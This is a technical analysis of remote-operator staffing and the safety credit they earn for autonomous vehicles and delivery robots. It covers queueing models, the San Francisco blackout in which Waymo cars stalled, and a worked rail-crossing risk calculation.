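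Current standards leave this gap open. ISO 10218-1, the 2025 standard for industrial robots, requires emergency, protective and normal stop functions, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*. Existing machinery and robot standards were written on the assumption that a machine becomes safe when it stops or loses power, according to Ding and colleagues. ISO's planned standard for balancing robots, 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is still a committee draft. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028.

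The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not apply to a humanoid delivering parcels in a street. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. It would therefore cover a robot that walks by itself and occasionally signals for help, but not one that a person steers all the time.

A balanced standstill also lasts only as long as the battery and the software keep working. If the robot has half an hour of charge left, a remote operator has time to make it sit down or to send someone to support it. That response needs its own alarm at a set battery level and a person close enough to reach the robot if the command to sit fails.

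## One operator room for many robots

The estimate of about 3 minutes for dealing with a stalled robot left out any wait for a free operator. In a process plant, the alarm appears in front of someone who is already watching that unit. A company with hundreds of robots usually has a few people answering requests from the whole fleet, so a request can sit in a queue before anyone sees it. That wait is part of the detection time, so it leaves less of the allowed time for the operator to decide and act.

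### How long a request waits

Call centres use the Erlang C formula to estimate the chance that a caller finds every operator busy and has to wait. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) describes its use for remote operators of driverless vehicles. The formula's inputs are the number of operators on duty (N) and the average number who would be busy if nobody had to wait (A). The value of A is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes.

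$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{A^k}{k!}+\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}$$

Suppose 1,000 robots each ask for help once in 10 hours, and an operator needs 3 minutes per request. The room receives 100 requests an hour, which make 5 hours of work, so A is 5. With 8 operators, the top of the fraction is 25.8 and the bottom is 154.5, so about 17% of requests have to wait. The chance of waiting longer than a time t is

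$$P(\text{wait} > t) = P_{\text{wait}}\; e^{-(N-A)\,t/s}$$

where s is the average length of a request. For 30 seconds the exponential is 0.61, so about 10% of requests wait longer than that. If an operator has to start within 30 seconds to prevent the accident, the queue alone makes the response fail one time in ten. That uses up a PFD of 0.1 before anyone has made a mistake.

| Operators | Share of time each is busy | Requests that wait | Wait over 30 seconds | Wait over 5 minutes |
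|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 50% | 11% |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 23% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 56% | 8% | 4% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 1.6% | Under 0.01% |

With 8 operators, queueing delay hardly matters when a hazard leaves 5 minutes to spare. But each operator is idle more than a third of the time, and if a manager removes two to save money, half the requests wait longer than 30 seconds.

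At the same workload per operator, fewer requests wait a long time in a larger room. If the company splits the fleet between two rooms of four operators, 25% of requests wait over 30 seconds instead of 10%. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) reports the same effect with real traffic data. One team covering three counties could be smaller than three separate teams combined.

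The formula assumes that any operator can answer any request and that each request stays in the queue until someone answers it. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its software matches each request with an agent certified for that kind of task. For a rare and difficult task, N is then much smaller than the number of people in the room. Waymo also wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers, which shortens the queue, but a car that won't move until it has an answer stays in the queue.

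### What a surge does to the queue

Requests can wait a long time even when the room has spare capacity. If requests in the example rise by half, to 150 an hour, the 8 operators can still just keep up, since together they can handle 160 an hour. But 74% of requests wait over 30 seconds, and 35% over 5 minutes.

If requests triple to 300 an hour, the queue grows by 140 an hour. A robot that asks for help at the end of the first hour waits about 52 minutes. If the rate then returns to normal, the operators clear the queue at 60 requests an hour and take 2 hours and 20 minutes to catch up.

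The plant benchmarks of about one alarm per operator in ten minutes, two at most and a flood above ten don't transfer directly, because a plant operator can deal with some alarms at a glance, while a remote operator has to look at an unfamiliar street each time. In the normal example, each operator receives 2.1 requests in ten minutes, already at the upper end of what a plant operator can manage. In the tripled case, each receives 6.3, which would not count as a flood in a plant. But an operator who needs 3 minutes per request can finish only 3.3 in ten minutes, so the queue keeps growing.

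An alarm flood fills the operator's screen, but Waymo's agents may not notice an overload. They return to a pool after each answer and receive the next request from there, so they can work at a steady pace while hundreds of cars wait. A company therefore has to measure how long cars wait, since the number of requests per operator can look normal during an overload.

### Why robots ask at the same time

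Erlang C assumes that robots request help independently, like callers with unrelated problems. But robots in one fleet run the same software, so a situation that one cannot handle is usually a problem for any other that meets it. Motional told Markey that in 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. Better lane changing and avoidance have since cut that share to about 6%. One weakness had caused nearly all the operators' work, and an update that reintroduced such a weakness would reach every car.

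Shared maps are another common cause. Goodall describes how a map provider could insert a "digital fence" that automated cars will not cross, whatever their own sensors detect. Goodall is writing about governments that stop traffic on purpose, but a mistaken map entry would have the same effect on every car that uses the map.

Goodall also estimates that 19,072 operators working in shifts could serve the whole country if all American driving were automated and each car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. The 397-hour figure comes from how often Waymo's test cars in California disengaged their automation in 2018, which is not the same as how often today's cars ask for advice. Goodall then considers Boston, which has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at a given moment. If they all asked for help at once, the last car would wait more than half an hour, even with all 19,072 operators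 on duty.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, calculate how many operators are needed when requests arrive in batches. In the service they consider, a car sends its situation in advance, software simulates several ways it could develop, and a different person chooses a path for each, so one car occupies many people at once. The same reasoning applies when one event causes many cars to request help. In their analysis, the number of operators needed grows in proportion to the size of the batch.

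Suppose the 100 hourly requests in the example arrive as five batches of 20. If each request takes exactly 3 minutes and all 8 operators are free when a batch arrives, 12 of the 20 robots wait at least 3 minutes. That is 60% of requests, compared with less than 1% under Erlang C for the same hourly total. Daw and colleagues still conclude that remote centres are much more efficient than a safety driver in every car, which is probably right. But a company that staffs for the hourly average will have far too few operators when a batch arrives.

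### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later. Traffic lights went dark across the city while Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying passengers.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also asks a remote agent to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company set up these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. During that Saturday's outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and requests for confirmation spiked. The agents fell behind, and cars waited at intersections for an answer.

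The fullest account of the consequences is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with state regulators on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that blocks the way for other units |
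| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for 7th Street and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | Staff call Waymo's hotline for emergency services and ask it to move the car |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue; the city tells companies to keep their cars away |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls the hotline because a Waymo car is blocking Grant Avenue and another fire unit |
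| 5:53 p.m. | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Staff call again about the car blocking the ambulance; Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. In the end the mayor contacted the company directly. Six months earlier, on 8 June, dispatchers had called the same hotline five times without getting an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

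Driverless cars also blocked seven of the city's transit vehicles, one for 41 minutes. SFMTA counted 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six the Saturday before, and thinks the true number was much higher because staff were too busy to write reports. It cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

During the blackout, emergency calls rose by about 40% and calls to the fire department by 58%. The blackout therefore both kept the remote operators busy and made a car stopped in the street more dangerous. Multiplying an ordinary demand rate by an ordinary failure probability would miss this connection, as it would in a plant's alarm flood.

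#### What the published numbers can explain

Waymo at first treated its count of stopped cars as a trade secret. It later disclosed that 829 of its cars were in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. and that they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, nearly two per car. In 96% of cases the car then drove on. In the rest, about 64 stops, someone had to collect the car. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops.

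Comparing the stops with the 7,000 dark signals suggests how often the layer was too slow. If every stop took place at a dark signal, cars stood for over two minutes at up to 23% of them. A response with a two-minute limit would then have had a PFD as high as 0.23, even though nearly all the cars eventually moved. The comparison is rough because some cars may have stopped in traffic jams, and Waymo has not disclosed how many requests the cars sent.

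The size of the spike is also unclear. Waymo reported in February 2026 that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time. If it had as many that day, and all 7,000 crossings took place before the service stopped, each with its own request, the agents would have received nearly 1,500 requests an hour. They could have kept up if each request took less than about 2.9 minutes. Average demand alone is therefore unlikely to explain the backlog. A sharp evening peak, work for other cities or a shortage of agents certified for the task could each have caused it.

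Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the system for sorting and assigning requests may have been inadequate, which can cause far longer delays than a shortage of staff would. Smith also noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others. The operators would then have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the system handles each car separately.

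#### What Waymo changed

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain said that the cars coped with the early part of the outage, but that requests overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo apologised for the disruption. Its main change is that it can now message the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals don't need to send requests (Jain, quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also started ranking operational problems by urgency and given its hotline staff more training. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the company also promised to keep a line open to the city during large events.

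The fleet message is the strongest of these measures because it stops cars from sending requests that would join the queue. But it depends on someone recognising the outage, and it deals with only one cause. An earthquake could knock out the traffic signals, block roads with rubble and cut the phone network at the same time. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, contrasted the 50 minutes on hold with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. Company representatives did not say when they would have more capacity to respond.

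San Francisco wants regulators to require an emergency plan from each company, scaled to the size of its fleet, and joint exercises to test it. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, and she and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University favour extra permit conditions above a certain fleet size, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports. Fleet size matters more as ridership grows. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week across all its cities in February 2026, and about 357,000 a week in California alone by September.

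### How many robots one person can supervise

Only Waymo has published enough to calculate a ratio of cars to agents. *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. Waymo still treats its official ratio as confidential and declined to give it at the San Francisco hearing.

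| Company | What it told Senator Markey about staffing |
|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 agents on duty, over 3,000 vehicles |
| Zoox | No number; it watches how busy staff are, and can add staff, move work to another centre or offer fewer robotaxis |
| May Mobility | A "relatively small number" of agents in one centre |
| Aurora | No number; two centres, 12-hour shifts |
| Tesla | No number; two centres |
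| Motional | No number; one centre |
| Nuro | No number; centres in the United States |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey complains that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help. Without that figure, we can learn little about waiting times from the ratio of agents to vehicles. If all 3,000 Waymo cars were on the road and a request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle up to 2.8 requests per car per hour. If it took 3 minutes, they could handle about one per car every two hours. The ratio does show that nobody is steering each car remotely, but the cars could still be requesting help fairly often. Human Progress, a website that collects news of technological progress, nonetheless takes the 70 agents as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The same site reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator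 for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule.

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) estimates that one person could supervise 18 to 66 vehicles if the job were to watch every merge onto a highway. The lower figure assumes that each merge follows the last without a gap. Real merges come at irregular times, and a person who is busy 100% of the time would never clear the queue. At the 63% workload of the 8-operator room, the lower estimate falls from 18 vehicles to about 11.

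Colley and colleagues tested whether one person can handle several requests in parallel and found it feasible within limits. Participants were more satisfied with two requests than with one. But they were alert and rested, and the researchers leave open whether the result would hold in other conditions. By the standard of Bridges and colleagues, Aurora's staff on 12-hour shifts would count as slightly fatigued, which doubles the error rate.

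### When a stopped robot can't wait

Companies can reasonably reply that if the robot has already reached a safe stop, a long queue wastes time and money but hurts nobody. Zoox, like Aurora, designs its vehicles to pull over without help. The reply is right for most requests, and a company that can show this needs no credit for its operators.

The cars in the blackout had stopped, but many were in intersections and traffic lanes. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should not count as level 4, the level at which a car can reach a safe state without human help. A stop can also become dangerous later, when an ambulance turns into the street or a train approaches the crossing. The robot's own sensors may not detect this, in which case its request stays in the queue with the same priority as a question about a dirty seat.

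Ranking requests helps if the system can recognise the urgent ones. Suppose 5% of requests in the example are urgent, and the next free operator always takes them first. In normal operation, the share of urgent requests that wait over 30 seconds falls from 10% to under 5%. During the surge, when requests triple, urgent requests wait 25 seconds on average, and about 30% of them still wait over 30 seconds. The queue of ordinary requests grows without limit.

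Giving urgent requests priority across the whole room works better than reserving one operator for them, both in normal operation and in the surge, provided that every operator is trained to answer them. A reserved operator would be busy a quarter of the time in normal operation, so about 22% of urgent requests would wait over 30 seconds. In the surge, about 72% would.

In San Francisco, the dispatchers were the ones who knew which cars were urgent, and they had to report it by phone. Ranking requests inside the operator room would not have helped the ambulance while the dispatcher's call about it was on hold. The hotline therefore needs its own staff or the same priority as an urgent request from a robot, and response drills should start with the dispatcher's call.

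## A worked credit for a remote operator

A remote operator has minutes to act when a delivery robot stalls on a level crossing, so this is one of the better candidates for a credit. AI Incident Database's *Report 1557* (2022) covers a Starship delivery robot that a freight train ran over at a crossing in Oregon, a collision similar to the one in Miami.

IEC 61511 does not apply to delivery robots, but a company can still use its reasoning. All the rates here are illustrative. A company runs 500 robots, and each one stalls on a rail crossing 0.01 times a year. The robot's own recovery routine fails one time in ten, and so does the remote operator. The company's target is at most 0.001 train strikes a year.

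| | One robot | 500 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls a year | 0.01 | 5 |
| Still stalled after the robot's own recovery | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Still stalled after the remote operator's response | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Compared with the target of 0.001 | Passes by a factor of 10 | Misses by a factor of 50 |

A single robot meets the target even without the operator, so a company that applies the target to each robot doesn't need the credit. A company that applies it to the whole fleet needs a further layer, with a PFD of 0.02 (SIL 1) if it credits the operator and 0.002 (SIL 2) if it doesn't. The batch reactor showed the same difference of one SIL.

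The target covers all strikes, including those that hurt nobody, such as the Miami collision. If one strike in 100 injured someone, the fleet would cause 0.0005 injuries a year, which would meet a target of 0.001 injuries a year. The company therefore has to decide whether the target covers strikes or injuries before it does the calculation.

The stall rate is the least certain input. Fox Business' *SEE IT* (2026) reports that Coco had operated in Miami for over a year and that its robots crossed the same tracks "multiple times a day". At three crossings a day, that is one stall in about 1,100 crossings. A single event is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 200 to one in 43,000, and choosing a site because an accident happened there biases the estimate upwards. But even at one stall in 10,000 crossings, a robot that crosses twice a day would stall 0.07 times a year, seven times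 the rate in the example.

### One robot, one crossing or the whole fleet

The per-robot figure doesn't depend on how many robots the company buys. With 10,000 robots, the figure would still pass, and trains would hit about one robot a year.

The fleet figure can mislead too. If the company split into five firms of 100 robots, each would have 0.01 strikes a year instead of 0.05, but the railway would be no safer. A fleet total also makes a large company look worse for doing more deliveries, some of which may replace van trips that carry their own risks.

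The risk to train crews and people who live by the line depends on how many robots use a crossing, regardless of who owns them. If the 500 robots spread evenly over 25 crossings, each crossing has 0.002 strikes a year, twice the target. If they all use the same crossing, it has 0.05. A regulator should therefore look at each crossing and at the total for the area, count every company's robots, and give each company a share of the limit. The per-robot figure is still useful to the designer. A fleet target of 0.001 strikes a year allows each of the 500 robots at most two strikes in a million years.

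The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards text of Part 2 allows targets specific to a site or to an operating company, so it does not settle the matter. In a plant the two are often nearly the same, because the hazard stays in one place and the same people work near it.

### When demands stop being rare

When demands come more than about once a year, IEC 61511 uses a rate of dangerous failures instead of the PFD. For SIL 1, the Bureau of Indian Standards text of Part 1 sets this rate at 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ an hour, or one failure in roughly 11 to 114 years. The second edition treats frequent demands as a separate mode, but IEC's *Corrigendum 1* (2016) adds that the continuous-mode criteria normally suit that mode, so engineers still use the hourly rate.

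The reason for the two measures is that equipment can break without anyone noticing. If demands are rare, a routine test will probably find the fault before the next demand. If demands are frequent, nearly every hidden fault meets a demand first. With λ for the rate of hidden faults, D for the rate of demands and T for the time between tests, the number of missed demands a year is

$$f = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1 - e^{-DT}}{DT}\right)$$

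provided that staff repair the fault after the first miss.

Suppose a software fault that makes the remote centre discard crossing alarms occurs once in ten years, and five robots stall each year. With a yearly test, the average PFD is 0.05, and multiplying it by five demands gives 0.25 missed alarms a year. The formula gives 0.08, because there can't be more missed alarms than faults. With monthly tests the two methods nearly agree, at 0.021 and 0.018. This supports Kenexis's objection that test frequency, not the calendar year, should separate rare demands from frequent ones.

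A fleet's robots share a remote centre, so the centre can exceed the limit of one demand a year even when no single robot does. Each robot's recovery routine acts once in a century, whatever the size of the fleet, so a PFD is the right measure for the routine. The centre receives demands from all 500 robots. If it has to act only when recovery has failed, it gets one demand every two years, and would get more than one a year if the fleet exceeded 1,000 robots. If it has to act on every stall, it gets five a year.

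Unlike failures from hidden faults, the operator's mistakes keep rising in proportion to demands, because each request is a new chance to misread the screen. The operator's PFD is still meaningful when requests are frequent, but a tenfold reduction then leaves many more accidents than when requests are rare. The crossing sequence therefore combines a safeguard that each robot rarely uses with one that the whole fleet uses often. *High/Continuous Demand Hazardous Scenarios in LOPA* gives a method for such combinations that keeps the general LOPA framework.

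### Independence from the broken robot

Multiplying the two factors of 0.1 is valid only if the faults that defeat the recovery routine don't also defeat the operator. Suppose nine stalls in ten happen because the software can't decide what to do, and one in ten because a motor or battery has failed. If the routine clears all the software stalls and none of the hardware ones, its PFD is 0.1, as in the example, but every robot left for the operator has broken hardware. An operator who can drive away 90% of all stalled robots may be unable to move any of these. If so, and driving is the only response, the operator's factor is 1 and the fleet has a strike every two years.

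The operator may also have only the robot's own sensor data to go on. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, study how a car moves on after an emergency stop and find that its own sensors and driving system are the operator's main source of data. Their list of almost 30 reasons for such a stop includes faulty sensors, a failed power supply and a lost radio link, each of which could also leave the operator without reliable information.

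Delivery robots have had similar failures. *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* describes a crash in which three sensors on a Serve robot failed at once and the robot ran into a bus shelter. The shelter's glass was also hard to see in the robot's video, so an operator watching might have missed it too.

The alarm is more independent if the company's server raises it. The server can record when a robot enters a crossing and sound the alarm if the robot has not reported leaving within a minute. A flat battery, a dead radio or a computer fault would each set it off. The server still needs the robot's correct position on entry, which a camera at the crossing could confirm.

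A remote operator can also cause the stall, for example by steering a robot onto the tracks and stopping there. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar, 2026) repeats the rule that someone else must then respond. But in its worked example, an operator closes a valve by mistake, and the alarm still gets its full factor of ten even though the same operator seems to receive it. A robot company can avoid this conflict by sending the crossing alarm to a different operator.

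### Time before the train

Suppose the operator needs 2 minutes to notice the alarm and call the railway, the railway needs 2 minutes to reach the driver, and the train needs 1 minute to stop. The robot stalls at a random moment, so the chance that a train arrives within those 5 minutes depends on how often trains run.

| Time between trains | Train arrives within 5 minutes | Train arrives within 10 minutes, the limit under the half rule |
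|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 17% | 33% |
| 2 hours | 4% | 8% |
| 6 hours | 1.4% | 3% |

On the half-hourly line, a robot that crosses just after a train has passed cannot rely on the timetable to give its operator almost the full half hour. Operation Lifesaver's *delivery drivers*, a rail-safety page for people who deliver food, warns that trains can come at any time, on any track and from either direction. The robot would therefore need a signal from the railway that the line is clear.

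The 2-minute figure also holds only if the alarm sounds promptly, and a centre that relies on passers-by to raise it can lose most of the time it has to respond. The Miami witness quoted by Fox Business said the train came within minutes of the delivery driver's call to Coco, so the robot had probably spent most of its 15 minutes on the tracks before that call.

### The written response

Operation Lifesaver tells American drivers who stall on a crossing to get far away, call the number on the blue and white sign and give the dispatcher the crossing's ID. A remote operator may not be able to read the sign through the robot's camera. The company should store the number and ID of every crossing on its map, and keep its robots off any crossing for which it has neither.

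The operator should make the call before trying to move the robot, and the procedure should forbid asking a passer-by to pull it off the tracks. Pulling it off would put a person in front of the train, a far worse outcome than the one the target covers.

A car may have to damage something to clear the tracks. On 17 November 2026, a driverless Waymo car stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego reversed through a lowered gate arm to get clear, breaking it, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* (2026). No train hit the car. The written response should permit such damage in advance, because an operator may otherwise lose time deciding whether it is allowed.

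### Practice and staffing

With five stalls a year and, say, 20 operators, each operator handles a crossing alarm about once every four years. For an operator under high stress and slight fatigue, the practice formula from Bridges and colleagues then gives an error probability of 0.20. One drill a year lowers it to 0.08, and four a year lower it to 0.04. Kröger and Brettin also expect more errors when a quiet shift suddenly turns demanding.

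The alarm must also go to the front of the queue, because in the surge example from the previous section an ordinary request could wait 52 minutes, longer than the gap between trains on a half-hourly line. If one stall in ten happened during such a surge, the wait alone would add about 0.1 to the PFD.

Faults in a fleet can easily occur together. In late August 2026, several Coco robots leaving their station in Chicago rerouted at the same moment and blocked a pavement, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Coco attributed this to a deployment error. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of Part 1 requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as several vessels emptying into one emergency tank. Many robots stopped on one corner would reasonably count as another such state.

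The operator's reliability depends on whether someone is available and whether that person responds correctly. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* calculates how many supervisors a fleet needs for 99.9999% reliability, but that figure covers only availability. An available operator who makes a mistake one time in 25 is 96% reliable.

### What credit this crossing deserves

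Suppose the company has fixed everything it can. The server raises the alarm, the operator calls the railway first, crossing alarms go to the front of the queue, and each operator does four drills a year. The alarm equipment has a PFD of 0.02, the operator has a PFD of 0.037, and the railway fails to warn the train 2% of the time. The layer works only if the equipment, the operator and the railway all succeed and the train is not too close.

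| Time between trains | PFD of the whole response | Risk reduction factor | Strikes a year for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.23 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 2 hours | 0.11 | 9 | 0.06 |
| 6 hours | 0.09 | 11 | 0.04 |

If the operator can only try to drive the robot away, the company should claim no credit. With all the improvements, it can defend a factor of 4 on the line with half-hourly trains. It can defend a factor of 10 (a PFD of 0.1) when trains are at least three hours apart, or on busier lines if the railway can tell the robot that the track will stay clear for long enough. The example doesn't support a factor above 10.

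The fleet still misses its target in every row, and better operators alone can't fix that. Even an operator who never made a mistake would leave the fleet at about 0.03 strikes a year on the six-hourly line. The cheaper remedy is to keep robots away from crossings. If the company avoided 98% of crossings by assigning each robot to one side of the railway, the original 0.05 strikes a year would fall to the target of 0.001. On the half-hourly line, it would have to avoid about 99%.

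If the company adds an automatic safety system instead, it can't use an ordinary fault message as the fallback. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text of Part 1, when such a system detects a dangerous fault in itself and an operator must respond to an alarm to reach safety, the alarm is part of the safety system and must be independent of the basic control system.

### Carrying plant numbers over to robots

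The operator's 0.037 comes from a formula for process plants, so the conclusion depends partly on whether such numbers hold for remote operators. There is a good case that the method carries over, because the operator notices, decides and acts in both settings, and time, stress, practice and written procedures should matter in both. Much of the evidence used for chemical plants already comes from nuclear control rooms. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, apply the performance shaping factors from control rooms to remote operators of driverless vehicles, and even to the driving software. Fatigue, for example, corresponds to worn sensors or a shortage of computing power in the vehicle.

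The failure probabilities are harder to transfer. Plant operators know their plant, can often compare several instruments and may have a colleague outside who can look at the valve. Remote operators get all their information through one interface, with delays and dropouts, and may never have seen the street. Correa-Jullian and colleagues also point out that real traffic may not give an operator time to judge how dangerous a situation is. The blog that published *AV Safety with a Telepresent Driver or Remote Safety Operator* (2022) calls safe remote driving "a strong claim, requiring strong evidence". Phoning a railway is much simpler than driving, but it is reasonable to require strong evidence for a credit too.

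Published work has so far used the structure of plant analysis more than its numbers. Correa-Jullian and colleagues propose factors without failure probabilities. Kröger and Brettin build "scenario trees", chains of yes-or-no questions that follow a stopped car to its possible end states, for five of the reasons they list for a car stopping. They developed the trees in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people and gave the branches no weights. Designers can therefore use the trees to find outcomes they had overlooked, but not to estimate how often those outcomes would happen. Kröger and Brettin think operator errors are rather likely at first and may become fewer with experience, which is a reason not to assume 0.1 for a new centre.

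A robot company can replace the borrowed numbers faster than a plant can, because its operators answer real requests all day. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that the Korean delivery service's robots cover more than 7,000 km a month, 99.2% of it without human help. Operators therefore help with about 56 km a month, which would be about 560 interventions if each lasted 100 m. In the earlier calculation, supporting a PFD of 0.1 for the operator, after doubling for stress, took 59 drills without a failure. A fleet of this size would generate that many ordinary requests in about three days.

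Those requests would give good evidence of how quickly operators notice a message and how often they misread a scene, but little about crossing emergencies, because a robot stuck behind a bin doesn't put the operator under the same stress. At five real crossing stalls a year, the company would need twelve years to reach 59. It can instead insert staged crossing alarms into the live queue without warning, with a test line in place of the railway's number. Unlike the index-card drills at chemical plants, this would also test whether the operator notices the alarm.

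Twenty operators who each faced four staged alarms a year would produce 80 results, enough to reach the 59 in about nine months if nobody failed. But Correa-Jullian and colleagues note that software updates can change the operators' tasks, procedures and tools. A company that redesigned the operators' screen every three months would have to run about three times as many drills, or show that each redesign left the crossing response unchanged.
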